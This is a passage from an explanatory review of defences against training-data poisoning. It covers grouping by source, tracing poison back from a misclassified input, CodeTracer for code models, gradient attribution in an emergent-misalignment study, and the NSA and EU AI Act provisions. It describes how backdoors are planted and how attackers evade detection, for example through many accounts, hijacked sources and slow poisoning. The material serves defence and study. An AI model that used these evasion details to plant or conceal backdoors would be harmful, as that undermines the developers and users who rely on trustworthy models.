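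With two classes, an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, so grouping helped a lot against the larger attacks. It lowered accuracy against the smallest one, probably because wrongly removing an honest device loses all its data. The results are also inconsistent. When each device supplied 100 examples, neither defence improved accuracy once half the devices were dishonest, but the table shows a large gain at that point.

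Grouping worked better in a test on images of handwritten digits, which used the support vector machine attack by Biggio and colleagues. It greatly improved accuracy with only 90 trusted images. However, the training set had only 120 images, so a defender might have done nearly as well by training on the 90 trusted ones alone.

This test can fail if an attacker uses many sources. If the 101 dictionary emails come from 101 accounts, each group contains one email and the test again measures a change from 0.905 to 0.904. This is a realistic problem, because the spammers who attacked Gmail's filter had many accounts. A developer could group by something harder to fake than an account, but would have to guess what the attacker's accounts had in common. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to future work.

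An attacker could also take over a source with a good record. If most of the source's data is still useful, removing it would lower accuracy, so the test would keep all of it, including the poison. The experiments don't cover this case because no device sent a mixture of good and poisoned data. Like RONI, grouping also fails to detect backdoors whose trigger is missing from the trusted examples.

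### From a bad result back to the data

After an attack succeeds, the developer has an input that makes the model misbehave, evidence that wasn't available before training. Shan and colleagues use that input to find the training examples responsible.

In one experiment, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10's training images by adding a yellow square and changing the label to one they had chosen. The trained model then gave that label to any picture with the square. Starting from one misclassified picture, their method worked as follows:

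1. It estimated how the model's final layer would change if the model forgot each training image, and used these estimates to divide the images into two groups.
2. It made a copy of the model forget one group, by training it to give every label equal probability on those images while still doing well on the rest.
3. It tested the copy on the misclassified picture. If the copy was at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model, the group was innocent.
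4. It set the innocent group aside and divided the remaining images again, until it could not separate them any further.

The test in the third step is

ℓ(F(a), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(a), y)

Here *a* is the misclassified picture, *y* is the wrong label, *F* is the original model and F⁻ is the copy that has forgotten a group. A low loss ℓ means the model is confident in the wrong label. The original model's loss averaged 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model forgot an innocent group and rose to 6.91 when it forgot a poisoned one.

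The method found 98.9% of the poisoned images in about 11 minutes, and 99.5% of the images it flagged were poisoned. In a separate test on face recognition, attackers who knew about the method made their poisoned data resemble clean data. The change hardly affected the tracing, but it reduced the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%.

These are strong results, but 10% is a lot of poison, and the method did worse in some later tests. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports weaker performance when the training data is unbalanced. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a code-completion model, usually with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. It missed between 17% and 89% of the poison, depending on the attack.

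The paper's own method, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. It gives an unsafe completion to a language model, which describes the unsafe behaviour and picks out the relevant code. A search then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks whether each one has the same unsafe behaviour. Tracing one completion costs about $0.33. Removing the files it identified cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less.

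In one of these tests, though, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files out of 80,000. Only 20 files were poisoned, so about two out of three flagged files were clean. A developer could safely delete all 60, but should not ban the people who wrote them on this evidence alone. An attacker could also invent a bad completion to get somebody else's code removed, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review the reports.

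CodeTracer assumes that the poison resembles the bad output, which is reasonable for insecure code. It would probably fail on the lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German. Other methods are based on how examples affect the model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test of such methods on 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of them poisoned to plant a backdoor. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A new method based on the model's internal representations identified the poison with nearly 100% precision.

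Gradient methods have become much faster, but their accuracy is uneven. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed all 939,343 examples of a post-training dataset in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They also studied models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, a side effect called emergent misalignment. For each model, they compared the gradients of its harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples.

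A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for one model, but only 60.4% of the time for the other. Guessing would give 50%. The study didn't involve an attacker. It shows that searching a full post-training dataset is now feasible, but the 60.4% result is far too weak to justify accusing a supplier.

Finding the bad examples also doesn't identify who supplied them. Shan and colleagues note that a company needs logs or other records to trace the examples to an unreliable supplier or a breached server. *UTrace* (2024) describes a tool that traces poison directly to the data's owners and produces either a ranking or a list of suspects. The main tests involved ten owners, which is closer to a group of hospitals sharing data than to the open web.

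### Official guidance

The NSA guidance is the most detailed official advice on these tools. The NSA wrote it with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It isn't binding, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency encourages these organisations to review it (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025).

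The guidance recommends a signed, append-only log of changes to the data. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version, and developers should verify the database before every training run and stop if the check fails. For datasets made up of web addresses, it recommends hashes, checks at download, and regular checks by the maintainer for changed content. These steps would stop the lapsed-domain attack and probably most editing of stored data.

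The advice on web crawls is much weaker. The NSA repeats a suggestion by Carlini and colleagues to trust a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then need many sites. But the Pravda network already publishes the same articles on many sites, so a similar rule for text could favour propaganda. It would also discard useful pages that exist in only one place. The NSA advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better infrastructure exists. It calls filtering by the developers of large models "a best-effort endeavor".

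Later experiments cast doubt on some of the guidance's other recommendations. It suggests adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents planted a gibberish backdoor however much clean text they used, and Clarke and colleagues found cases where clean data made a backdoor stronger. The guidance also treats gradual changes in a model's performance as more likely to be natural and sudden ones as more likely to be an attack. That may often be right, but an attacker could poison a system slowly.

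It also asks suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" is reasonable, since nobody can certify the absence of a backdoor they can't detect, but it means an honest supplier could certify a poisoned dataset.

### European Union law

Unlike the NSA guidance, the EU's AI Act is binding. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of critical infrastructure. It requires technical measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data, which it calls "data poisoning". Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage their data properly, which includes considering how they collected it and where it came from. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

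The Act doesn't specify which technical measures a provider must use. A provider might comply partly by checking hashes and signatures, which would protect against edits to data it already trusted. Many ordinary spam filters are not high-risk systems, so Article 15 would not have required their developers to defend against the dictionary attack.

The summaries that Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish would not have stopped any of the attacks in the table above. Outsiders would need a record of individual documents to check whether somebody had changed a particular page, and the law doesn't require companies to publish one.
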